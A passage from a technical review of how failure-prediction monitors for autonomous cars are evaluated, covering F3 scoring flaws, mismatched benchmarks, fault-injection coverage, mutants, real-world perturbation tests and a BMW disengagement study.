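| Mutants | 48 / 74 / 69 | 69 / 100 / 96 | 65 / 57 / 57 | 43 / 95 / 84 | 98 / 93 / 93 |
| Average | 31 / 86 / 57 | 44 / 99 / 85 | 60 / 79 / 75 | 24 / 88 / 66 | 96 / 94 / 94 |

In the 2022 study, ThirdEye had higher precision everywhere and higher recall everywhere except in moderate weather, where it was two points behind. In the 2024 study, it still had higher average recall, but its precision was far below SelfOracle's. It stayed well ahead on mutants, so the reversal comes from the two weather benchmarks.

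The ranking also depends on the lead time. Both studies cite earlier work in the simulator as showing that three seconds are enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour, the speed of these cars. At three seconds, the 2024 scores are 62 for ThirdEye, 61 for SelfOracle and 84 for the 50 networks. SelfOracle's lead over ThirdEye comes from the shorter warnings, where it scored 89 against 69 at one second and 75 against 66 at two.

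### What F3 rewards

F3 is the F-beta score with β = 3. Written with the counts of hits, misses and false alarms, it is

F3 = 10 × TP / (10 × TP + 9 × FN + FP)

One missed failure therefore weighs as much as nine false alarms. Both studies justify this by arguing that a miss can lead to a crash, while a false alarm only annoys the driver. This is reasonable, but neither study derived the factor of nine from the actual consequences of these errors.

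The trouble is that F3 can be high for a monitor that does nothing useful. If 30% of the scored windows precede a failure, an alarm that always sounds has a precision of 30% and a recall of 100%, so its F3 is

10 × 0.3 × 1 / (9 × 0.3 + 1) = 0.81

or 81 on the scale used here. A monitor with 90% precision and 75% recall would score only 76. With a base rate of 50%, the permanent alarm would reach 91, and with 1% it would drop to 9.

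ThirdEye's 2022 result in extreme weather was 30% precision and 100% recall, which a permanent alarm would also get if the base rate were 30%. ThirdEye probably did better than a permanent alarm, because one of its weaker versions had only 15% precision in the same weather, which would be worse than guessing at that base rate. Readers can't confirm this from F3, because the formula ignores true negatives. They need the number of safe windows and the score of a permanent alarm on the same data.

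### An F3 of 33 that should be near 68

One number in the 2022 results does not fit the formula. SelfOracle's average precision and recall in extreme weather were 23% and 87%, which give

10 × 0.23 × 0.87 / (9 × 0.23 + 0.87) = 0.68

The paper's table has 33. Stocco and Nunes also tested a version of SelfOracle that used the mean score of each window instead of the maximum. Its precision (17%) and recall (71%) were lower, but its F3 scores at the three lead times are the same 33, 32 and 33, which looks like a copying mistake.

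Another possible explanation is that the researchers calculated F3 separately for each weather condition and then averaged the scores, which can give a lower result than calculating F3 from the average precision and recall. This may have happened in moderate weather, where SelfOracle's precision and recall at three seconds imply an F3 of 71 but the table gives 59. However, a drop from 68 to 33 would require very uneven results across conditions, and ThirdEye's best version shows almost no such gap on the same drives. Averaging also cannot raise F3 above what the averages imply, yet the autoencoder version of ThirdEye scores 79 in extreme weather, where its precision and recall imply 72. Only the original data could show what happened.

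This discrepancy affects the paper's claim of a 49% improvement, which comes from the ratio of the average scores, 85 / 57 = 1.49. With 68 in place of 33, SelfOracle's average becomes (68 + 69 + 69) / 3, or about 69, and the improvement falls to 24%. In extreme weather alone, the reported improvement of 142% would fall to about 18%. ThirdEye would still have scored higher in 2022, so the discrepancy does not explain why the ranking later reversed, but ThirdEye's initial lead would have been much smaller.

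### What changed between the studies

The 2024 benchmark has the same number of drives as the 2022 one, but 265 failures instead of 349. The new windows may have excluded the other 84. If windows cover more frames, some failures no longer have enough normal driving before them.

Grewal and colleagues changed the windows because different computers had recorded the three parts of the benchmark at different frame rates. Earlier evaluations had treated 15 frames as one second throughout, so an alarm counted as three seconds before a failure came 45 frames before it. That is 1.5 seconds at 30 frames a second and 4.5 seconds at 10. The actual rate is hard to determine. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) reuses many of the recordings and gives their rate as about 10 frames a second, but it also equates 100 frames with three or four seconds, which would mean 25 to 33 frames a second.

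Using the real frame rate is an improvement, and Grewal and colleagues say it changed the results of the two older monitors. It is unclear how much of the change it explains, because they apply the new windows to all three benchmarks in one passage and mention only extreme weather in another. ThirdEye's biggest loss was in moderate weather, where it fell from 80 to 47. If the windows there stayed the same, something else caused that loss.

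The two studies also used different thresholds. In 2022, both monitors had a threshold meant to give 5% false positives in normal driving. The 2024 study reported each monitor at its own best setting: 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and Monte Carlo dropout, and 0.1% for the ensembles. With one-second windows, these targets correspond to 180, 36 and about four false alarms per hour of normal driving.

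The stricter threshold probably helped raise SelfOracle's precision in extreme weather from 23% to 72%. But its recall also rose, from 87% to 95%, and a stricter threshold alone cannot raise recall. ThirdEye's threshold stayed at 5%, so it cannot explain the monitor's fall from 85 to 66 either. The new windows, the different set of failures or some other difference in the scoring must account for part of the change.

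Grewal and colleagues picked the best settings by comparing F3 at five thresholds. They appear to have used the same failures to choose the threshold and to report the result. They also showed the best three of 63 dropout configurations and the best three of 30 ensembles, but only one configuration each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Selecting configurations after the test favours methods with more configurations to choose from.

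The 2022 study had a milder form of the problem. It fixed the threshold in advance but compared the best of six versions of ThirdEye with the better of two versions of SelfOracle. The three ThirdEye versions that took the maximum in each window all scored between 83 and 85, so the choice among them made little difference.

Selection can't explain much of the ensembles' lead. They did well at all five thresholds, and even the group of five networks averaged 90. They also had the strictest false alarm target of any method in the table and still caught more failures than ThirdEye did at 5%.

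### Which safe windows produced the false alarms?

Both papers are unclear on this point. When describing the metrics, the researchers count false positives and true negatives in "nominal simulations", meaning sunny drives by a healthy network, but in their results sections they say precision is "measured in anomalous conditions". The slides from Stocco and colleagues' talk on ThirdEye show false positives in a "nominal window", which could be part of a sunny drive or a quiet stretch of a stormy one.

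Stocco and Nunes add that precision is lower than the 95% they expected from the threshold because of the anomalous conditions. They confuse the false positive rate with precision. On a sunny drive without failures, every alarm is false, so precision would be zero however good the monitor was.

The meaning of the weather results depends heavily on which drives the safe windows came from. If they all came from sunny laps, a monitor could get a perfect score just by detecting rain, because its alarms during safe driving in the rain would not count. Safe windows from the stormy drives would be a much harder test. In SelfOracle's original evaluation, the false positive rate was more than twice as high in unusual conditions as in normal ones.

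The 2024 results contain one clue. In moderate weather, the 50 networks had a precision of 100% at one and two seconds before a failure but 72% at three. If the false alarms came from a fixed set of sunny laps, moving the detection window further from the failure should not add any. They could appear if the researchers also changed the length of the windows, so the clue is not conclusive.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, directly tested how much difficult safe cases matter. They searched for situations where networks with Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain but steered correctly. Adding these cases lowered a monitor's F3 by up to 18 points. That is twice the gap between SelfOracle and ThirdEye in 2024, so a different mix of safe cases could easily change their order again.

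### "Without any false alarms"

Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that deep ensembles detected most misbehaviours "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. With five networks, this was true for mutants at all three lead times and for moderate weather at one and two seconds. In extreme weather, precision was 42% with either five or ten networks, so 58 of every 100 alarms were false.

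The ensemble of 50 networks had no false alarms in extreme weather, but its precision was 72% in moderate weather and 94% on mutants at three seconds. No ensemble in the detailed results had perfect precision throughout. The difference between 5 and 50 networks is easy to miss in F3 scores, because a monitor with perfect recall and 42% precision still scores 87.

### Ensembles that were not driving

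SelfOracle and ThirdEye can work with an existing driving network, but the methods in the 2024 study could not, because Monte Carlo dropout needs extra dropout layers and an ensemble needs many networks. Grewal and colleagues therefore trained new versions of DAVE-2 on more than 32,000 images of normal driving and kept only those that could drive several laps without a failure.

The failures, however, came from existing recordings in which the original DAVE-2 or a mutant was driving. An ensemble scored on such a recording measures how much its own members disagree about the images, not how uncertain the network that drove off the road was. In this experiment the ensemble worked much like SelfOracle, as a separate system that takes the camera image as input, although Grewal and colleagues present it as a monitor with access to the driving network's internals.

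That could still be useful. Networks with the same design and training data probably do badly on the same images, so a car could run five of them as a monitor that needs little computation. The link is weaker for mutants, because healthy networks monitoring a mutant's drive could not detect its defect, only the unusual views that appear once the car has drifted out of position.

A manufacturer might instead let the ensemble drive, using the average of its steering angles. The ensemble might then get through a bend where the original network failed and fail somewhere else, so testers would need new drives instead of the recorded failures to measure how many of its own failures the ensemble predicts.

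### A third order on many of the same recordings

Ayerdi and Iriarte's 2023 study gives yet another ranking. Their method, MarMot, alters each camera image slightly and checks whether the steering changes as it should. For example, if the image is mirrored, the network should steer by the same angle in the opposite direction. They compared MarMot with SelfOracle, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks on 65 failures in bad weather and 180 caused by mutants, all from the ThirdEye recordings. They did not run ThirdEye because they considered it too computationally demanding for small onboard computers.

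| Monitor | Recall, weather | Recall, mutants | False positive rate, normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Ensemble of ten | 26% | 22% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 17% | 46% | 20% |
| MarMot, mirrored image | 54% | 43% | 20% |
| MarMot, higher contrast | 17% | 88% | 20% |

An ensemble of ten caught about a quarter of failures in Ayerdi and Iriarte's study, compared with over 90% in the 2024 study, even though an alarm at any point in the stretch of driving before a failure now counted as a hit. The threshold was probably much stricter. Ayerdi and Iriarte set it 10% above the highest score in their reference recordings of normal driving, so a single odd frame in those recordings could raise it enough that a monitor almost never gave an alarm. At that threshold, the ensemble had no false alarms, while SelfOracle had many.

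Another difference is that Ayerdi and Iriarte trained ten copies of each mutant, so all members of the ensemble had learned with the same kind of defect and may have agreed on wrong steering angles. This can't explain the low recall in bad weather, where the networks were healthy.

The false positive rates come from only ten stretches of normal driving, so one false alarm adds ten percentage points. Having so few safe cases also inflates precision. An alarm that always sounded would have a precision of 65 / 75, or 87%, on the weather failures and 95% on the mutants.

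In Stocco and Nunes's experiment, SelfOracle, which uses only the images, caught 97% of mutant failures one second ahead and 54% three seconds ahead. This counts against their main argument for ThirdEye, that an image-only monitor cannot capture failures caused by bugs or poor training in the driving network. In one example, a mutant goes straight on at a right-hand bend, and SelfOracle reacts only once the car is off the road. ThirdEye caught practically all the mutant failures at every lead time, so its advantage was mainly earlier warning. MarMot's contrast test also caught 88% of them using only the network's inputs and outputs.

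*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared the two kinds of information more directly on two newer systems. LaneSegNet maps the lanes around the car, and VAD plans the car's path. For each system, Advani trained one monitor on the network's internal activity and another on information visible from outside, such as its predictions. The monitors predicted large errors in the map or path, not crashes. Those without internal access did better, with an AUC-ROC of 0.825 against 0.780 for LaneSegNet and 0.924 against 0.868 for VAD. Attention maps may still help on DAVE-2, but to show that a monitor needs them, ThirdEye would have to beat not only SelfOracle but also a monitor that uses the images together with the steering angles.

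### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should test all monitors on the same failures and publish the list, so that any change in the number of failures, such as from 349 to 265, can be explained. They should set window lengths in seconds, using the frame rate of each recording. A single minimum lead time, based on how long the car needs to react, would be more informative than an average over one, two and three seconds.

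The safe windows have to be the same too. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares SelfOracle with a new method that alters the camera images with an image generator. Both are tested on the same 196 crashes, but the table lists 3,142 safe cases for SelfOracle and only 480 for the new method. The best version of the new method has a precision of 66% against SelfOracle's 37%, even though its false positive rate is higher, at 15% against 6%. If its false positive rate stayed at 15% over 3,142 safe cases, it would raise about 470 false alarms alongside its 141 hits, and its precision would be 23%.

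The common set of safe windows should include difficult drives that ended well and exclude recordings used to train the monitors. Results for sunny and bad weather should be shown separately. Reporting the F3 score of an alarm that always sounds would show how much of a monitor's score comes from the base rate.

Each monitor then needs the same limit on false alarms. Stocco and Tonella, in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that monitors of this kind reach high recall only by accepting many false alarms, so comparing recall at different false alarm rates does little to show which monitor is better. *EvoEye* (2026), a later driving study, compares its monitors at the same target false alarm rate of 5%. A limit such as two alarms per hour would be easier for a driver to judge and would also settle how to count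 repeated alarms.

Finally, the researchers have to set the thresholds on data they don't use for the final scores. They can set the thresholds on separate laps of normal driving, then check on further laps whether the false alarm rate is what they intended. If they want to use F3 to choose between several thresholds, dropout rates or ensemble sizes, they need a second set of failures for that choice. Those failures should preferably come from different tracks and mutants, since neighbouring stretches of one drive are too similar to count as separate data.

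## Injected faults and anomalies as test cases

Researchers caused nearly all the crashes in the SelfOracle and ThirdEye studies by changing the weather or damaging the driving network. Real failures are too rare to fill a test set. A car that crashes once in 100,000 hours would have to drive for 50 million hours to produce 500 crashes, and someone would then have to work out from the recordings what went wrong and when. Testers who inject a fault know what it is and exactly when it began, and they can repeat the drive without it to see what difference it made.

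Many injected faults do no harm, so the share of faults that a system detects or handles is a different measure from the share of failures that a monitor predicts, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Coverage, or the chance that a system handles a fault

In the late 1960s, Bouricius and colleagues at IBM studied computers that recover from a fault by switching in a spare part. As Bobbio (1990), in *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, recounts, they reduced the whole recovery process to one number, the coverage factor:

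c = P(the system handles the fault | a fault occurs)

Arnold extended the idea to repairable systems in 1973. Small changes in c matter a lot. If two computers can take over from each other and each breaks down once in 10,000 hours, one or the other breaks down every 5,000 hours on average. If takeovers work 99% of the time (c = 0.99), a takeover fails about once in 500,000 hours. At 95%, a takeover fails about once in 100,000 hours.

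*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes how to estimate coverage by experiment. Testers pick a fault at random and also pick what the system will be doing when they inject it, because a fault may be harmless while the machine is idle. They inject the fault, watch for a fixed period and record whether the system handled it. If it handled N of n faults, the estimated coverage c is N / n.

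They applied this to Delta-4, a European design for computer networks that keep working when one computer fails. In a test network of four computers, the researchers forced pins on the chips of one computer's network controller to 0 or 1, in almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each. The fault produced an error in 93% of the experiments. They left out the other 7%, since a fault that never produces an error doesn't test the recovery mechanisms.

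An early version of the system tolerated 85% of the remaining faults. The best version tolerated all but 18 of 4,019, for a coverage of 99.55%, with 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%. The reliability of the network depends on the share of faults it doesn't handle, which could be anywhere from 0.30% to 0.66% even within these narrow limits. Under optimistic assumptions, Arlat and colleagues calculated that the network would run 2,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure. With the uncertainty in the coverage figures, the range was 800 to 4,000 times.

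Confirming very high coverage also takes many experiments. According to *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation*, accurately estimating a coverage of 99.999% requires more than 100,000 injections. At that coverage, only one fault in 100,000 escapes on average.

### Test weights and field weights

An experiment of this kind measures coverage for the mix of faults that the testers injected. If faults of type i make up a share wᵢ of all faults, and the system detects a share cᵢ of them, total coverage is

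c = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ

Suppose a monitor detects a common fault 99% of the time and a rare one 20% of the time. Testers inject 500 of each, but on the road 98% of faults are the common type.

| | Detected | Share of injected faults | Share of faults on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault | 99% | 50% | 98% |
| Rare fault | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| Total coverage | | 59.5% | 97.4% |

Each total is correct for its own mix of faults. The higher one, 97.4%, better predicts how many faults the monitor will detect on the road, but it hides how poorly the monitor detects the rare fault. That fault makes up 2% of faults on the road and 62% of the faults the monitor misses. The higher total is therefore misleading if the rare fault is also the one that kills people.

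Injecting equal numbers of each fault type is still sensible. A sample of 1,000 faults in field proportions would have included only about 20 of the rare type, and the 20% detection rate for that type would have been based on four detections. Testers can measure each type separately and apply the field weights afterwards, which is called stratified sampling. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) works out confidence limits for such estimates. The field weights are often the hardest part to get, and coverage depends on them. If the rare fault's share were 10% instead of 2%, coverage would fall to 91%.

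The system's workload also affects the results. Folkesson injected faults into a processor built for spacecraft and found that the estimated coverage depended on the sequence of inputs. For a car, the equivalent of the input sequence is the road and the traffic.

Schirmeier (2015) showed that coverage, the share of faults a program survives, is an unsound way to compare different programs. If a program has 1,000 places where a memory fault could strike, and faults in 200 of them cause a failure, its coverage is 80%. Adding 1,000 memory cells that the program never uses raises its coverage to 90%, even though 200 places are still dangerous. Similarly, adding empty road to a driving test can raise the share of harmless faults.

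### Diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262

Car makers meet a form of coverage in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Its diagnostic coverage is the share of a hardware part's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. If λᵢ is how often failure type i occurs per hour, and the mechanism catches a share cᵢ of those failures, then

diagnostic coverage = Σ λᵢcᵢ / Σ λᵢ

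The definition includes the field weights. The standard treats 60% as low coverage, 90% as medium and 99% as high. Regulators in other industries use similar figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published work on using fault injection to get coverage factors for its risk models of digital control systems.

Diagnostic coverage resembles recall, because both divide the cases caught by the cases that should have been caught. But diagnostic coverage counts hardware failures, many of which would never make the car crash, and it leaves out false alarms. A mechanism with 99% coverage would keep that figure even if it also shut down a healthy steering computer once an hour, so engineers have to control false alarms through other requirements, such as availability targets. A figure of 99% therefore does not mean that the mechanism predicts 99% of crashes or that its alarms are reliable.

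### DriveFI: 5,000 random faults and no hazard

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how rarely a fault in driving software endangers the car. Their tool, DriveFI, injected faults into two driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, running in simulators. They counted a hazard when the car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

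They began with about 5,000 random injections, which took several weeks and produced no hazards. In 2,400 of these runs, they flipped bits in the graphics processor that ran Nvidia's system. Only 1.9% of those faults changed the steering, throttle or brake commands without crashing the software, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. The researchers did not count these as hazards because they expected a backup system to take over, but the crashes and freezes may well be failures that a monitor ought to report.

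Three things protected the car. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a new value soon replaces a wrong one. It also combines data from several sensors and smooths its outputs. And most of the time the car has plenty of room, so a brief push on the throttle changes little.

DriveFI's guided method looks for the exceptions. It calculates a safety margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop

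where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is above zero. In one example, a car on a motorway has a margin of 20 metres until another vehicle cuts in and reduces it to 2. If a fault now raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, the margin becomes negative and braking can no longer prevent a collision.

To find such moments, the researchers recorded drives without faults. They then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the software's variables influence one another, to estimate the car's speed and heading one step after each possible fault. The possible faults covered 41 types, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, across 2,400 frames in each of three Apollo drives. The researchers then simulated the faults that DriveFI estimated would turn a positive margin negative.

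The search took less than four hours and selected 561 faults, of which 460 (82%) caused a hazard. They were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the software first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. One of the three drives had no critical frames because no other vehicle was near the car in its lane.

The 82% is the precision of DriveFI's fault selection. Its recall is unknown, because nobody simulated the remaining candidates, roughly 295,000 of them. The reported speed-up of 3,690 times compares the four hours with 615 days of testing every fault. But 615 days would cover only one of the three drives, and the four hours leave out the 54 hours spent simulating the selected faults. Correcting both figures gives 1,845 days against 58 hours, a speed-up of about 760 times.

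Random injection was inefficient, but it found 0 hazards to guided injection's 460 partly because it tested milder faults in easier places. The 460 hazards are 0.16% of the candidate faults in the three drives, so 5,000 random picks from that list should have produced about eight. Many of the random injections were bit flips in Nvidia's system on motorways, while the guided ones set Apollo's outputs to extreme values in city traffic.

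### One experiment, two denominators

Suppose we test a perfect fault detector and a perfect failure predictor on DriveFI's faults. The detector raises an alarm whenever a fault is present, while the predictor raises one only when a hazard is coming.

| | 5,000 random faults, no hazards | 561 guided faults, 460 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detector: share of faults detected | 100% | 100% |
| Fault detector: alarms followed by a hazard | 0% | 82% |
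| Failure predictor: share of faults detected | 0% | 82% |
| Failure predictor: share of hazards predicted | undefined | 100% |

Evaluators have to state whether they are counting faults or hazards, because the choice changes a monitor's score. On the random faults, counting faults gives a perfect failure predictor a low detection rate, and counting hazards makes every alarm from a perfect fault detector a false alarm. Evaluators who count hazards also have to run each drive to the end, because the injection alone doesn't show whether the fault caused one.

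The guided faults are useful for finding weaknesses and for collecting enough failures to measure recall. They can't show how often the car would fail on the road, because DriveFI selected them for being dangerous. The 82% in the middle of the table reflects that selection, so reporting it as a monitor's precision in traffic would be a mistake.

### Do mutants behave like real defects?

Hardware faults such as flipped bits are fairly easy to imitate, but programming mistakes are harder. Software testers make mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and check whether their tests detect the change.

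Just, Jalali and colleagues asked in 2014 whether mutants are a valid substitute for real faults. They collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs, and tests that exposed each bug. For 73% of the bugs, those tests also caught additional mutants. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation. The remaining 17%, often mistakes in the algorithm itself, could not be represented well by any simple change to the code.

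Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs. This supports using mutants to compare test suites, but it doesn't show that a monitor that predicts 90% of the failures caused by mutants will predict 90% of those caused by real bugs.

Neural networks need different mutations, since most of their behaviour comes from training. *DeepCrime*, a tool that Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella presented in 2021, derives its mutations from studies of real mistakes in deep learning projects. For example, it can corrupt some training labels, remove training data or change the learning rate. Training is partly random, so even two copies of a network without defects differ. DeepCrime therefore trains several copies with the defect and several without it, then checks whether their performance differs by more than chance would explain.

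Basing mutations on real mistakes makes the type of defect plausible, but testers still choose how much of it to inject. A network with 5% wrong labels may drive almost normally, while one with 50% may leave the road at the first bend. Stocco and Nunes reasonably left constantly failing mutants out of the ThirdEye benchmark, since a manufacturer would notice such a network. The most important mutants for evaluating a monitor pass ordinary tests but fail occasionally, and an equivalent of the 2014 study for driving monitors would need a collection of real driving networks with defects of that kind.

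### Pasted obstacles and real ones

Injected anomalies raise the same doubt. If researchers paste a picture of a sheep onto a photograph of a street, a detector may react to the outline of the paste instead of the sheep. The Fishyscapes benchmark, which Blum, Sarlin and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets researchers check for this because it includes both pasted and real objects. Its Static set contains street photographs with objects blended in from other pictures, while its Lost & Found set contains photographs of real obstacles, such as boxes, placed on the road. A detector gives every pixel an anomaly score, and the main measure is average precision, which is close to AUC-PR.

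One detector in the original comparison measured how typical the network's internal features were of its training data. Its best version had an average precision of 62% on the pasted objects and 4% on the real ones. Another method, which trained the network to estimate its own uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, scored 31% and 34%. A researcher choosing between these two using only pasted objects would have picked the one that did far worse on real obstacles.

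Part of the drop in average precision from 62% to 4% could come from the base rate. Real obstacles on the road are often small and far away, so fewer pixels are anomalous, which lowers average precision. But the false positive rate at 95% recall does not depend on the base rate, and it rose from 17% to 47% for the same detector, so the real obstacles were also harder to separate from the street. The two sets also contain different streets, so the pasting may not be the only reason for the difference.

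### Seventy-two perturbations, tested on paper and on a street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) assembled 72 ways of disturbing camera images and the distance measurements of a LiDAR, a laser scanner. They injected these anomalies into recorded data and then into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself at 20 kilometres an hour along a public street with parked cars.

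A network modelled on DAVE-2 steered the car from camera images. The researchers measured how far each perturbation changed the network's steering output on the recordings, and whether the car completed the route on the street. The rank correlation between steering error and failure rate was 0.56, so the recordings gave some indication of which perturbations would cause failures on the street. But none of the five worst perturbations on the recordings was among the five worst on the street.

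Image compression caused less than half as much steering error, on average, as simulated raindrops did. On the street, the car failed at the three highest levels of compression but completed the route with the heaviest simulated raindrops. Small steering errors in the same direction can carry a car off course, while larger errors in different directions may cancel out.

The link was weaker for a second driving system, which used the LiDAR to detect obstacles. Randomly removing some of the laser points reduced its detections by 26%, but the car finished every run. Impulse noise reduced them by only 4%, yet the car failed at all three noise levels. The researchers saw parked cars briefly disappear from the system's view and return, which may have disrupted its route planning even though it barely changed the average over all frames.

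The 119 drives covered dozens of perturbations at several severities, so most combinations had a single run, and a second run might have ended differently. Some perturbations were never tested on the street because they took too long to compute. Two snow simulations needed more than 20 seconds for each laser scan, while the limit on the car was a fifth of a second.

The team also drove with real mud, sun glare and raindrops, and on a wet road. The original camera network failed 11 of 12 runs. It had managed the heaviest simulated raindrops but failed all three runs with real ones. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with real raindrops used a longer route, although the network completed that route three times in normal conditions. The simulated raindrops seem to have been too easy, at least for this camera.

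Simulated conditions were much more useful for training. A version of the network also trained on perturbed images completed all 12 runs. Simulated anomalies can evidently make a driving network more robust even when they are too unrealistic for measuring how often it will fail.

Steering error is only weakly linked to failure, so it is an unreliable label for evaluating a monitor. An evaluator who labels a frame dangerous whenever an injected anomaly causes a large steering error will give the monitor credit for predicting many events that do no harm on the road, and will miss some that end in a collision.

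### Foresee and the alarms that no crash followed

A false alarm may be a response to an unusual but harmless scene, or to a real danger that the vehicle escaped by luck. A recording of the drive can't distinguish these cases, but a simulator can return to the same moment and vary it.

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, built Foresee, a tool that looks for new failures by altering simulated drives that had no crash. A forecaster uses the positions and movements of nearby vehicles and pedestrians to find moments when their paths cross the self-driving car's path, or would cross it after a small change. Foresee then cuts out six or ten seconds around each of up to four moments and runs four variations. It replaces the nearest road user with another model, such as a faster car, or gives a nearby vehicle a random steering angle.

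The researchers tested two driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, in the CARLA simulator. They compared Foresee's forecaster with SelfOracle and random choice, using the same kinds of variation for all three. The table shows the average number of collisions in the ten-second simulations over three repetitions.

| Moments chosen by | InterFuser, 1,116 simulations | TransFuser, 695 simulations |
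|---|---|---|
| Foresee's forecaster | 94 (8.4%) | 28 (4.1%) |
| SelfOracle | 65 (5.8%) | 23 (3.4%) |
| Random choice | 33 (2.9%) | 21 (3.0%) |

Naziri and Stocco also report a failure rate of 34% for InterFuser, which is the number of collisions divided by the number of risky moments. Each risky moment had about four chances to produce a collision. The 8.4% is the share of simulations that ended in a collision.

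For InterFuser, the moments that SelfOracle ranked as most unusual were twice as likely as random moments to lead to a collision. None of the original drives contained a crash, so an ordinary evaluation would have counted every alarm at those moments as false, even though some evidently indicated danger. For TransFuser, SelfOracle was hardly better than chance.

A false alarm is still false even if a variation leads to a collision. When the steering angle is random, a nearby vehicle can hit the car at almost any time, which is why even randomly chosen moments led to collisions. The random row is therefore the baseline, and only collisions in excess of it are evidence for a monitor. Foresee also has to rebuild the traffic situation at the start of each clip, and an imperfect reconstruction may cause some of the collisions. Rerunning every clip without a variation would show how many collisions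 come from the reconstruction.

An evaluator could adapt the method by running the same number of variations around each false alarm and around randomly chosen moments without an alarm in the same drives. If 6% of the variations after false alarms crashed and 3% of the others did, the risk of a crash would be twice as high after the alarms. To the passenger they would still be false alarms, so the report should count them in the false positive rate and give the rerun results separately.

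Such reruns could also uncover danger that a monitor missed. For comparison, the researchers varied InterFuser's drives around every second instead of a few chosen moments. This produced 233 collisions. Foresee found about 40% as many in a tenth of the computing time. The 40% is only a rough guide to recall, because the clips overlap and several collisions can come from the same near miss.

### Severity, visibility and familiar faults

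Injecting faults and anomalies gives testers control that a fleet of test cars cannot. They can repeat the same bend with and without fog, share the recordings with other researchers, and test a monitor before the car is allowed on a road. The drawback is that the testers also decide how difficult the test is.

Severity is the most obvious setting. With simulated snowflakes at the lowest of five severity levels, the camera network in the Passat drove the route. At the other four levels, it steered so wildly that the drive could not properly begin. A test set made from the upper levels would contain plenty of failures that any monitor could predict, and one made from the lowest level might contain none. Jha and colleagues faced a similar choice and only doubled or halved values such as speed, because the driving software might have recognised a larger change as an error. Separate results for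 each severity level are more informative than one average, and the levels around the point where the car starts to fail are the most useful.

Injected anomalies can also be too easy to see, like the simulated rain in the SelfOracle study. A monitor that does well in such rain may miss a patch of ice, which looks almost like the rest of the road.

Finally, developers may tune a monitor on the same types of fault that they later use to test it. If they chose its threshold and design with fog in mind, new images of fog do not test it on a new type of problem. Popov and Strigini discuss a related limit for systems in which one component checks another. The reliability of the pair depends on whether the checker catches the particular mistakes that the main component makes, so it cannot be predicted from the reliability of each component alone. Injected mistakes may have a different mix of easy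 and hard cases from the main component's own mistakes.

Developers can reduce this problem by holding back whole types of fault until the final test. A monitor tuned on rain and fog could then be tested on glare, mud and defective driving networks. If the results list recall and false alarms for each type, readers can weight them by how often each type occurs on their own roads.

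## Predicting when safety drivers take over: BMW test drives

Self-driving test cars on public roads rarely crash, largely because a safety driver takes over when something starts to go wrong. These takeovers are common enough to train and test a monitor on, so researchers can use them instead of simulated crashes. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, did this with recordings from BMW development cars. The best monitor classified 89.1% of the test data correctly. It predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%.

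Half of the test data came from the seconds before a takeover. Takeovers are far rarer in ordinary driving, where a false positive rate of 15% would produce roughly one false alarm a minute. It is also hard to know how many of the takeovers prevented an accident.

### Vehicle state, planned path and camera images

For six months, the cars drove in a prototype autonomous mode on city roads and highways around Munich, by day and night and in sun, rain, fog and snow. Kuhn counted every disengagement, the moment when the automation hands back control, as a failure. Either the safety driver judged the situation too dangerous or complex and took over, or the car's safety system switched the automation off because the car no longer met some requirement, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles.

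Kuhn extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and trained separate classifiers on three kinds of data:

- Vehicle state: speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and how fast the car is turning.
- Planned trajectories: the 30 points that the car is due to pass in the next three seconds. The software makes a new plan ten times a second, so an unstable series of plans can be visible before the car's movement changes.
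- Camera images: the differences between four greyscale images taken one second apart, which make moving objects stand out.

Each classifier uses the last three seconds of data and outputs a failure probability ten times a second, smoothed over another three seconds. The combined monitor averages the three probabilities. Some of the original recordings lacked planned trajectories, so Kuhn added a month of drives for the final comparison, which used 2,624 disengagements.

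| Input | Accuracy | AUC-ROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

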